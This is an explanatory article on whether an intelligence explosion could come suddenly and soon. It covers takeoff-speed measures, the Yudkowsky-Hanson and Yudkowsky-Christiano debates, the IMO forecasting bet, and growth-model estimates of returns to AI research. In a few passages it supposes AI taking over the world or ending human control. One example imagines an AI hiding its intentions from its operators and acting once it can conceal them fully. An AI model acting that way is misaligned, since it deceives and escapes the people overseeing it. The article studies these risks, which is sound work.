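# Could an intelligence explosion happen suddenly and soon, and what do the schools of AI safety agree on?

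## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would make one sudden or near?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress fit into months or less. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the work and do it faster. This was a thought experiment for decades, but the leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to prepare for the possibility. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

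Arguments about an intelligence explosion often confuse takeoff speed with timelines. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Someone can expect human-level AI next year followed by a decade of steady improvement, or expect it in 2060 and AI far beyond human level within a week after that.

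### Good's argument

The idea got its name from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, already predicted that people would set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that people still cite. Its steps are these:

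1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore a better designer than the people who designed it. They managed to produce this machine, so it should manage to produce a better one.
4. The better machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats.
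5. Machine intelligence pulls further and further ahead of human intelligence.

Good left the fourth step implicit. Ord (2026) spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. The first four steps give a chain of machines, each better than its maker, but they don't establish how much better each one is or how long it takes to build. Suppose each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor improved on the one before. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2, so ability levels off even though every machine builds a better one. Or suppose each machine is 10 percent better than the last and always takes a year to build. Ability then grows exponentially at a constant 10 percent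 a year. For the growth rate to rise, the percentage gains have to get larger or the build times have to get shorter.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection using growth economics in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. New ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may stall because it needs an input that AI cannot supply. In either case, AI systems could do all AI research without causing an explosion.

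Good set a higher bar than his argument needs. The feedback loop can start once a machine is useful in AI research, even if it doesn't outperform everyone at everything, because even partial help with research helps build the next system.

### Self-improvement without an explosion

Writers usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they define the term differently. Ord uses it for any process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon dwindle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, a point the company says it has not reached. The broad sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether the process accelerates. Such loops are also common in other technologies. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips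 run the software that engineers use to design the next chips. AI could differ because AI systems might come to do all the work of AI research, whereas faster chips leave most chip design to people.

"Explosion" has a strict sense and a loose one. Cunningham and colleagues use the word only for the mathematical extreme in which AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. Ord, who works through the mathematics of that case, is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen, since some physical or practical limit would stop it first. Cunningham and colleagues call the more realistic case self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if neither the number of human researchers nor the supply of chips grows. For Chan and colleagues, a software-driven explosion requires such acceleration and must also fit years of advances into months or less. They concede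 that there is not yet a precise test for when one has begun.

### The software route and the hardware route

AI can improve AI through software or hardware. Software here means anything that gets more out of existing chips, including algorithms, data, code, training environments and the management of research. Hardware advances mean better chips or more of them. Ord lists feedback loops of both kinds. In hardware, AI could develop new processes for making chips or design better chips for today's manufacturing processes. In software, it could make training the next model cheaper or more effective. It could also adjust its own weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour, or rewrite its harness, the ordinary program that connects the model to its tools and tasks.

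The software route could be faster because its improvements can be used sooner. When an AI system finds a better training method, or a way to run on fewer chips, its developer can put the improved system back to work on research almost at once. A better chip design has to go through a factory first, and a larger supply of chips needs new factories and data centres, which take years to build. Many software improvements could therefore arrive in the time one hardware improvement takes. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more, but some software improvements don't need a new one. They also give a second reason to watch software first, which is that current AI systems are quickly getting better at the kind of work that produces software advances.

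In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider this route on its own by imagining that the stock of hardware stays constant once AI systems can do all of AI research. They ask whether software progress alone could then keep accelerating. That would be a software intelligence explosion, and it could go a long way before outsiders noticed, because developers use their newest systems internally first.

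### Three ways to measure suddenness

Duration is the oldest of the common measures. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). The scale is simple but hard to apply, because it doesn't cover a takeoff of three weeks and because, according to AI Impacts, the criteria for saying that a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

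In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic statistics instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the intervals could overlap, every growing economy would pass, since any four years that contain a one-year doubling also contain a four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent rate for the world economy. Doubling in one year requires growth of 100 percent.

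More recent work measures the acceleration of AI research itself, by counting how many years of progress at the earlier pace fit into one calendar year. If the pace rises tenfold, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. This directly tracks the process in which an explosion would start, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure AI progress. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how to weigh efficiency gains, where a new system does the old tasks with less compute (processing time on chips), against capability gains, where it does tasks that no earlier system could.

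These measures can give different results for the same events. The arithmetic in the following example comes from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose AI systems are perfect substitutes for people, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output grows by 3 percent a year. AI output starts at a little over 1 percent of the total and triples every year.

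| Year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.5 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.5 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

World output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, and the first one-year doubling starts at almost exactly year 4. This takeoff narrowly counts as slow on Christiano's test, because the first four-year doubling finishes about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. Annual growth rises from 6 percent to 102 percent in four years.

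Suppose that in the same world, AI systems take over all AI research at the start of year 3. The next twelve months bring as much progress as ten years would have brought at the old pace, ending with systems far beyond human ability. The output figures stay the same, because businesses and regulators need time to make use of these systems. This is an intelligence explosion when measured by the pace of research, but it is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale and still a slow one on Christiano's test.

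Such a lag is plausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for more than two decades, has suggested that AI could end the world before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the need for government approval could delay the cars but not the catastrophe. If that is right, the decisive events could be over before economic statistics showed anything unusual.

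### Steep is not the same as broken

A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. If the best AI systems gain ten points a year on some test and a new system gains fifty points overnight, that jump is a discontinuity equal to five years of progress. If the yearly gain instead climbs from ten points to twenty and then to a hundred through many small steps, progress is very fast but still continuous. In the imagined world above, AI output triples every year, so there is no discontinuity in output.

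*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares fast continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps in height but is still too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a model by Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. People used to call this a slow takeoff, a name Davidson considers misleading.

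Most of the dispute is among three schools. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the sudden-takeoff view that decisive capability may arrive abruptly, with little usable warning. Christiano and Davidson hold the fast continuous view that progress will have no great jumps but may become extremely fast. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors share this view, and in their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, superhuman programmers, superhuman AI researchers and superintelligence arrive within months of one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the normal-technology view that the effects of AI will spread over decades, as those of electricity did.

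### Soon or late, sudden or gradual

OpenAI described the four combinations of speed and timing in a 2023 statement, which appeared on the Alignment Forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In the table, "sudden" means that AI goes from human level to far beyond it in about a year or less.

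| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** (within about ten years) | Yudkowsky, who expects a jump; *AI 2027*, with a steep but continuous climb | OpenAI in 2023, as the safest case |
| **Late** (decades away) | Good, as of 1965 | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Some of these placements are loose. Many at OpenAI thought "soon and gradual" the safest combination, but that was a preference, not a forecast. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company now sees AGI as the product of steady, incremental improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is more about effects on the world than about what a laboratory might build. Davidson's interval of about four years is too long for the left-hand column and short for the right. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that collects old predictions, quotes Good's 1965 judgement that an ultraintelligent machine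 would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. That was up to 35 years away at the time, and the case for calling Good's takeoff sudden rests mostly on the word "explosion". Prominent present-day proponents of "late and sudden" are hard to find.

How fast an intelligence explosion would be and how soon it would start are separate questions, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. OpenAI argued that an earlier start makes a gradual takeoff more likely, because there would be fewer chips that a newly capable system could immediately take over and use (a smaller "compute overhang").

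The choice of starting point can also make two forecasters seem to disagree when they do not. Suppose both expect AI to match a typical office worker in 2028, to match the best scientists in 2032, and to be far beyond any human in 2033. The first defines human-level AI as matching the office worker, and so reports a short timeline and a five-year takeoff. The second defines it as matching the best scientists, and so reports a longer timeline and a one-year takeoff.

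## Why did safety researchers divide over speed, and what did both sides grant?

The sudden-takeoff view and the fast continuous view grew out of an argument that started on a blog in 2008. Everyone involved thought machines could one day far surpass people, but they disagreed about how much the world would have changed by then.

### One project against the world economy

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could improve its own system so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky called this "foom". The debate took place on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for.

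Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years but have never been able to redesign their own brains. An AI could work on its own design, so each gain in its ability to find improvements would help it find the next one. It could also copy itself and use a discovery at once, whereas a company has to train staff and wait for suppliers. He concluded that if a small team found the right design, its system might become able to take over the world within weeks, or even hours.

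Hanson started from the way economies gain from invention. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his position with mechanical gears, which led to steam engines and then railways through the work of many people over a long time. Inventors buy most of what they need from others, and their ideas leak out through rivals, customers and departing employees. A leading firm gains an edge over its competitors, but that edge is tiny compared with the whole economy. Hanson also expected a capable mind to consist mostly of a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. Thousands of firms would build and trade these, and a project that kept to itself would have to recreate everyone else's work.

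The two therefore disagreed about whether a mind's capability comes mostly from a few general design ideas or from accumulated detail. One team could find a few ideas and keep them secret, but no team could get far alone if capability depended mostly on detail.

Later events favoured Yudkowsky on generality and Hanson on diffusion. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the old debate in 2021, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo (the program that beat a Go champion in 2016), the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 and the language model GPT-3 as refutations of Hanson. GPT-3 is the best example, because OpenAI trained one fairly simple design on a large amount of text and it could do many tasks that had needed separate programs. Yudkowsky admitted that he had also been wrong, because events had gone further from Hanson's expectations than he had predicted. But Google, DeepMind and Meta all trained models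 comparable to GPT-3 within about two years, much as Hanson's account of leaking ideas would suggest.

### What evolution got for its investment

The 2008 debate used many analogies and few equations. In the 93-page report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to restate the question in terms economists could work with. The report centers on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. This return determines whether the feedback loop dies out or accelerates. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the returns curve it believed in and say which historical observations would rule it out. The evidence could come from human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips or decades of progress in chess programs.

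Evolution mattered most to Yudkowsky's own case. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Brains are expensive. A human brain is about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest.
2. Natural selection enlarges a brain only while the additional tissue adds more to survival and reproduction than it costs.
3. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in volume over about three million years.
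4. The benefit of additional brain tissue must therefore have stayed above its cost all that time. Since benefits normally shrink as a thing gets bigger, something must have been pushing them up.

Yudkowsky suggested that the cause was better "wiring", with each additional bit of tissue becoming more useful as the brain's algorithms improved. He also warned against the cruder reading that the brain's growth directly measures how much intelligence a bigger brain adds.

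Natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved. The same blind process of mutation and selection turned an ape-like ancestor into a species that builds nuclear reactors, in a short time by evolutionary standards. A designer that improves with every design should do at least as well, so Yudkowsky treated human evolution as a lower limit on the returns AI could get.

This is suggestive, but it does not firmly establish the lower limit. Human evolution is a single case, and people would not be here to discuss it if it had gone differently. Larger brains may also have helped mainly in contests with other large-brained members of the same group. Brains could then have kept evolving to be larger even if the extra size brought little benefit in science or engineering.

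### The slightly worse machine

In 2018, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* became the main statement of the case for a gradual takeoff. His short companion piece, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, reduced that case to two premises: a worse version of something is easier to build, and a worse version of AGI would have almost as big an impact. If so, by the time anyone can build a system that triggers an intelligence explosion, other people will already have built slightly weaker systems that have transformed the world.

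This is more than a truism because people would have a financial incentive to build the weaker AI first. Christiano argued that if a project could raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half that sum would almost certainly have bought an AI that could only transform the economy. Its owner would have made enormous profits in the meantime, so somebody would have funded it. Christiano thought the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

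Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds* section by section in September 2021. He accepted that a slightly worse machine will come first, but denied that it will have almost the same effect. Bitcoin, for example, had no forerunner a year earlier with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The last few percent of an ability can also change what it makes sense to do. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its intentions from its operators would have good reason not to act on them, but one that could hide all of them might act. The two could be a few hours of development apart, and nobody would have seen the first one do anything alarming.

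Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, which is true if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff tend to expect superintelligence later as well. Here again, takeoff speed is being confused with timelines.

#### Chimpanzees

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden takeoff. The two species separated only a few million years ago and have similar brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If an AI slightly worse than its successor is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and the successor will come as a shock.

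Christiano replied that evolution selected individual animals for surviving and reproducing, not for the ability to do research, even if that ability would eventually have been useful. Progress can come in large jumps on a measure that nobody is optimizing. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every version useful. Christiano thought a machine at the "chimpanzee" stage would be nothing like a real chimpanzee, and would almost certainly have been powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage over the rest of the world in 2018.

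Yudkowsky thought this explained why evolution took so long to find general intelligence, but didn't refute the main point. A fairly small number of genetic changes was enough to produce it, and a brain selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be able to design power plants. So small changes with enormous effects exist, regardless of what process is searching for them.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, separately asked whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees far better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will keep finding similar changes as soon as they become available. The answer to the first question is probably yes, since humans exist, but that does not settle the second. A large industry with thousands of researchers is less likely than evolution to overlook an easy and powerful improvement,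 though it still could. Ngo ended up only slightly more inclined towards a very fast takeoff.

Quintin Pope rejected the analogy with evolution altogether. People who use it typically compare evolution to AI training, and predict that something inside the AI will start to learn much faster than training can teach it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope attributed the human leap to culture instead. Most of what our animal ancestors learned died with them, and human abilities grew rapidly once people could pass their knowledge on. AI training already keeps what it has learned from one step to the next, so it has no similar gain to make by starting to retain knowledge. That weakens the analogy considerably, although an AI might make a leap for some other reason.

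#### Thresholds of competence

A takeoff could also be sudden if ability rises smoothly until it crosses some critical threshold. One candidate Christiano discussed is universality, the ability to learn more or less anything given enough time. An AI without it would stop improving at a limited level. Christiano argued that if universality is so valuable, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early. The first universal AI would then be weak, and would cross the threshold well before it could transform the world.

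Yudkowsky thought this "very plausibly true" but beside the point. He argued that a weak universal system would be an exciting result, and someone would soon run it with a hundred times the compute. He saw nothing in the argument to show that it would then take years to become dangerous, or that the world economy would have time to double first. This objection seems right, because an early crossing makes the first universal system less frightening but gives little evidence about how long it would take to reach dangerous ones.

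Understanding could have a threshold too, if it tends to emerge in many subjects at once. Christiano asked why it would. Yudkowsky offered the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as an example of many abilities arriving together. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3, which makes the big change much less surprising.

#### Closing the loop

Christiano said that AI that is great at self-improvement will come after AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, where each neutron that splits an atom releases new neutrons that can split more atoms. If 1,000 neutrons each produce 0.999 successors on average, the reaction has died out after 10,000 rounds. If the average is a fifth of a percent higher, at 1.001, there are about 22 million neutrons after the same number of rounds.

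Christiano did not expect a threshold like this to come as a surprise. He argued that if some system can "foom", or improve itself explosively, in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and the slower system would have taken off first.

The reactor example supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. With 1.001 successors per neutron, the reaction needs almost 700 rounds to double. That is quick in a reactor, where a round takes a small fraction of a second. If one round of AI research took a week, 700 rounds would take more than 13 years. Passing one successor per round leads to sudden growth only if the rounds are very short, or if a single discovery pushes the system far above that threshold.

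### Why they could not find a bet

In the 2021 exchanges, Christiano tried to express the disagreement as forecasts. He expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field until its output matched that of people. Its impact would then double in about a year, rather than in weeks. He thought Codex, a code-writing model OpenAI had released the month before, might start at less than $10 million a year in value and double every year.

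Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about its usual rate until AI abruptly killed everyone. He thought the decisive system might be an odd prototype that received little of the total investment. The Wright brothers' aircraft took up a negligible share of the world's transport spending, and the first nuclear reactor took up a small share of military research.

A week later, Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra tested these pictures on the history of Go. Before AlphaGo, programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's strongest Go system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, which put the system 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for additional hardware and inflated ratings,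 Christiano settled on about ten years.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that DeepMind's advance in Go was a big jump. Christiano thought it happened because hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did, and that such jumps become rare once an industry is spending billions on a problem. Yudkowsky doubted that money would reach the right part of AI research early enough. They came to describe this as a difference between "industry" and "innovation". It is a newer version of Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson.

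The disagreement still gave Christiano and Yudkowsky little to bet on, because both would forecast most things over the next few years by extending existing trends, and their forecasts differed mainly near the end. Christiano suggested betting that the world economy would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would count in Christiano's favour, but Christiano saw that Yudkowsky could win the bet only when the world ended.

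Christiano and Yudkowsky also cared about different measures. Christiano wanted to forecast revenue and test scores. Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back sales, so he thought a leap in ability need not produce a leap in income. Some people on the continuous side share this doubt about economic statistics. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo called world output overrated as a measure of both timelines and takeoff speeds.

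The two sides could disagree about the size of an advance even when the technical result was clear. In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought it might flatly contradict Christiano's view, because its predecessor seemed to need vastly more frames. But the predecessor also had a version that needed less data, and the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that this version would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero. The size of the jump therefore depended on which version of the predecessor one compared it with.

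Yudkowsky's forecasts were also much broader. Yudkowsky said it would be no great surprise if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano suggested a way to score such differences. If Yudkowsky gives each of five possible upsets a 20 percent chance, Christiano gives each 5 percent, and none of them happens, then Christiano assigned that outcome about 2.4 times the probability that Yudkowsky did. A long run of uneventful years would count against Yudkowsky, but only if Yudkowsky named the upsets beforehand.

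Christiano rightly objected that Yudkowsky could not claim AlphaGo and GPT-3 as successes without having made a forecast that they confirmed. But this objection concerns Yudkowsky's track record, and the sudden-takeoff view could be true and still predict nothing unusual until very late.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree in advance about investment. Christiano imagined trillions of dollars being invested in AI before the decisive moment, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on the sudden-takeoff view. The largest technology companies now spend several hundred billion dollars a year on data centres and chips, so Christiano has been right so far about spending, but revenues are still far below the trillions.

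### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a bet in whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. The IMO is an annual contest in which the world's best secondary-school students face six problems over two days. In November 2021 Christiano put the chance at less than 4 percent, then raised his estimate after looking through old problems and medal cutoffs. Yudkowsky heard that a forecasting site gave about 8 percent, and doubled that figure for his own estimate.

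Early in 2022, Christiano published the final numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave a probability under 8 percent, and Yudkowsky one over 16 percent, that an AI would be able to win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. They bet no money. If it happened, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, the standard score for giving an event twice the probability that someone else did. If it didn't, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit under the same scoring rule.

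AI models reached the gold-medal threshold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the last contest that counted for the forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* says its model worked under contest conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. Yudkowsky had made the better forecast about the gold medal.

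Christiano did better on a side prediction. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* also gives a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests, and includes a rule for deciding which problem that was. Under that rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, which both models failed to solve. A DeepMind system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which the system did not solve.

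Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40 percent, and of the chance of a hard takeoff from about 30 percent to 50 percent. The result is good evidence for the first change, which concerns timelines, because AI had mastered a difficult skill years before Christiano thought likely.

The case for the second is weaker. Christiano's reason for it was that an early gold would show that progress depends more on where people choose to put their effort and less on steady scaling. This has some merit, since developers put far more money into mathematical reasoning than anyone was spending on it in 2021. But progress, though faster than Christiano expected, was not especially jumpy. DeepMind's systems had missed gold by a single point in 2024, and Epoch AI found that the five problems solved in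 2025 were no harder than ones that AI could already solve.

The result is more relevant to the 2008 debate. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says the most impressive part is OpenAI's statement that it used general-purpose techniques and did not build the model for the contest. Yudkowsky expected that kind of generality, and Hanson did not. But two companies reached the same score in the same week, so this was not a case of one project getting far ahead of everyone else.

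### What neither side disputed

Hanson thought superintelligence was plausible, which surprised at least one other economist. That economist, writing on Econlib, agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and from many places at once. Christiano and Yudkowsky both assumed that AI could become powerful enough to remake the world or end human control of it.

They also agreed that AI would speed up AI research. Christiano described a point at which AI makes the whole field twice as productive. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure a whole field's productivity, and expected the decisive system to arrive before most research was automated. But his own argument was based on the idea that AI systems would help build better ones.

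In these debates, even a "slow" takeoff meant change much faster than most people would call slow. In 2008 Hanson compared machine intelligence with farming and industry, each of which had made the economy grow many times faster. Another change of that size would cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. Christiano's slow takeoff also meant growth far faster than today's. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

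Christiano's own example in 2021 was even steeper. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the interval kept halving, all the doublings after the first would take one year in total.

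## When does AI that does AI research speed itself up?

In Christiano's last example, each doubling of the speed of AI research takes half as long as the one before, but real doublings might not follow that pattern. Better AI systems add research labour, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. The next doubling takes less time only if the added labour outweighs the added difficulty.

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report shows this with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first of these, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Each doubling takes 50 percent longer than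 the last, so progress slows.

Now suppose that the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and that each later doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on. Together they take no more than eight months, however many there are.

Improvements get harder to find in both versions. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows less than twofold, and slows down if it grows more than twofold.

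### The growth model

Economists have a general version of this example. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe innovation across whole economies, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. They write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, and writing ^ for "to the power of", the model is:

increase in A per month = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Lambda (λ) measures how much additional researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ is usually lower because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At a λ of 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 68 percent faster.

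Beta (β) describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or proportional increase:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

Each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve if β is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if β is 2.

Before automation, E is the number of human researchers, which doesn't depend on A. After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives:

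growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Once research is fully automated, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

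The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it before any automation happens. Suppose software has improved at a steady rate while the human workforce grew. Each time E doubled, E^λ rose by a factor of 2^λ. For the growth rate to stay the same, A^β must have risen by the same factor, so A rose by a factor of 2^(λ/β), or 2^r. Each doubling of labour therefore came with r doublings of software quality, so researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research labour.

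For technology in general, r is well below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy, which makes r about 0.3. At that value, research effort growing 4.3 percent a year, its average from 1930 to 2015, sustains technological growth of only about 1.3 percent a year. For a software intelligence explosion, r for research on AI software would have to be more than three times as high.

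### Estimates from people and papers

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r for several kinds of software, mostly from the research group Epoch AI. They gave the most weight to image recognition, for which Epoch AI had compared growth in the number of researchers with how quickly developers reduced the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy. The central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles.

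Eth and Davidson also made a cruder calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large datasets improved by 28 percent a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. That would make r about 4, but they put little trust in the figure.

Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4. They set it above most of the figures for AI because those figures leave out two kinds of progress that might each double r: improvements made after a model's main training, and abilities that earlier systems lacked. They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data came from years when the supply of chips was growing. Both adjustments rest on judgement, and they are as large as most of the differences between fields.

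Later that year, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for three fields of AI. They approximated research labour by counting the papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They had only one average rate of software improvement for each field, so they assumed steady progress. They started from deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β and used Bayesian statistics to see which values fitted the data.

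| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

Chan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but stress that the uncertainty is substantial. Two of the three intervals reach well below 1, while the interval for language models, the most relevant field, stays just above it.

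The intervals also depend on the assumption that paper counts track research labour, which they may not do well. Language models use many ideas from other fields, such as residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which owe a lot to computer vision. Leaving those fields out doesn't change the estimate if they grow at the same rate as language model research. But Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, a count that included all the relevant work would show slower growth in labour and therefore a higher r.

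They also tried a different measure of research input, based on OpenAI's compute spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the industry roughly tripled each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues use rounder numbers, with research effort and efficiency both tripling each year, and get exactly 1.

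Those last two figures count compute as part of the research effort, but a software intelligence explosion would have to increase labour without adding chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour supplies only a third of research input, every estimate of r should be divided by three, which puts them all below 1. The size of the reduction depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. If it cannot, an r above 1 is not enough for a software intelligence explosion, according to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

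### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work out how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if compute and other bottlenecks did not get in the way. They average the central values from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
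2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the last.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, because 1.31 to the power of 8.5 is about 10.
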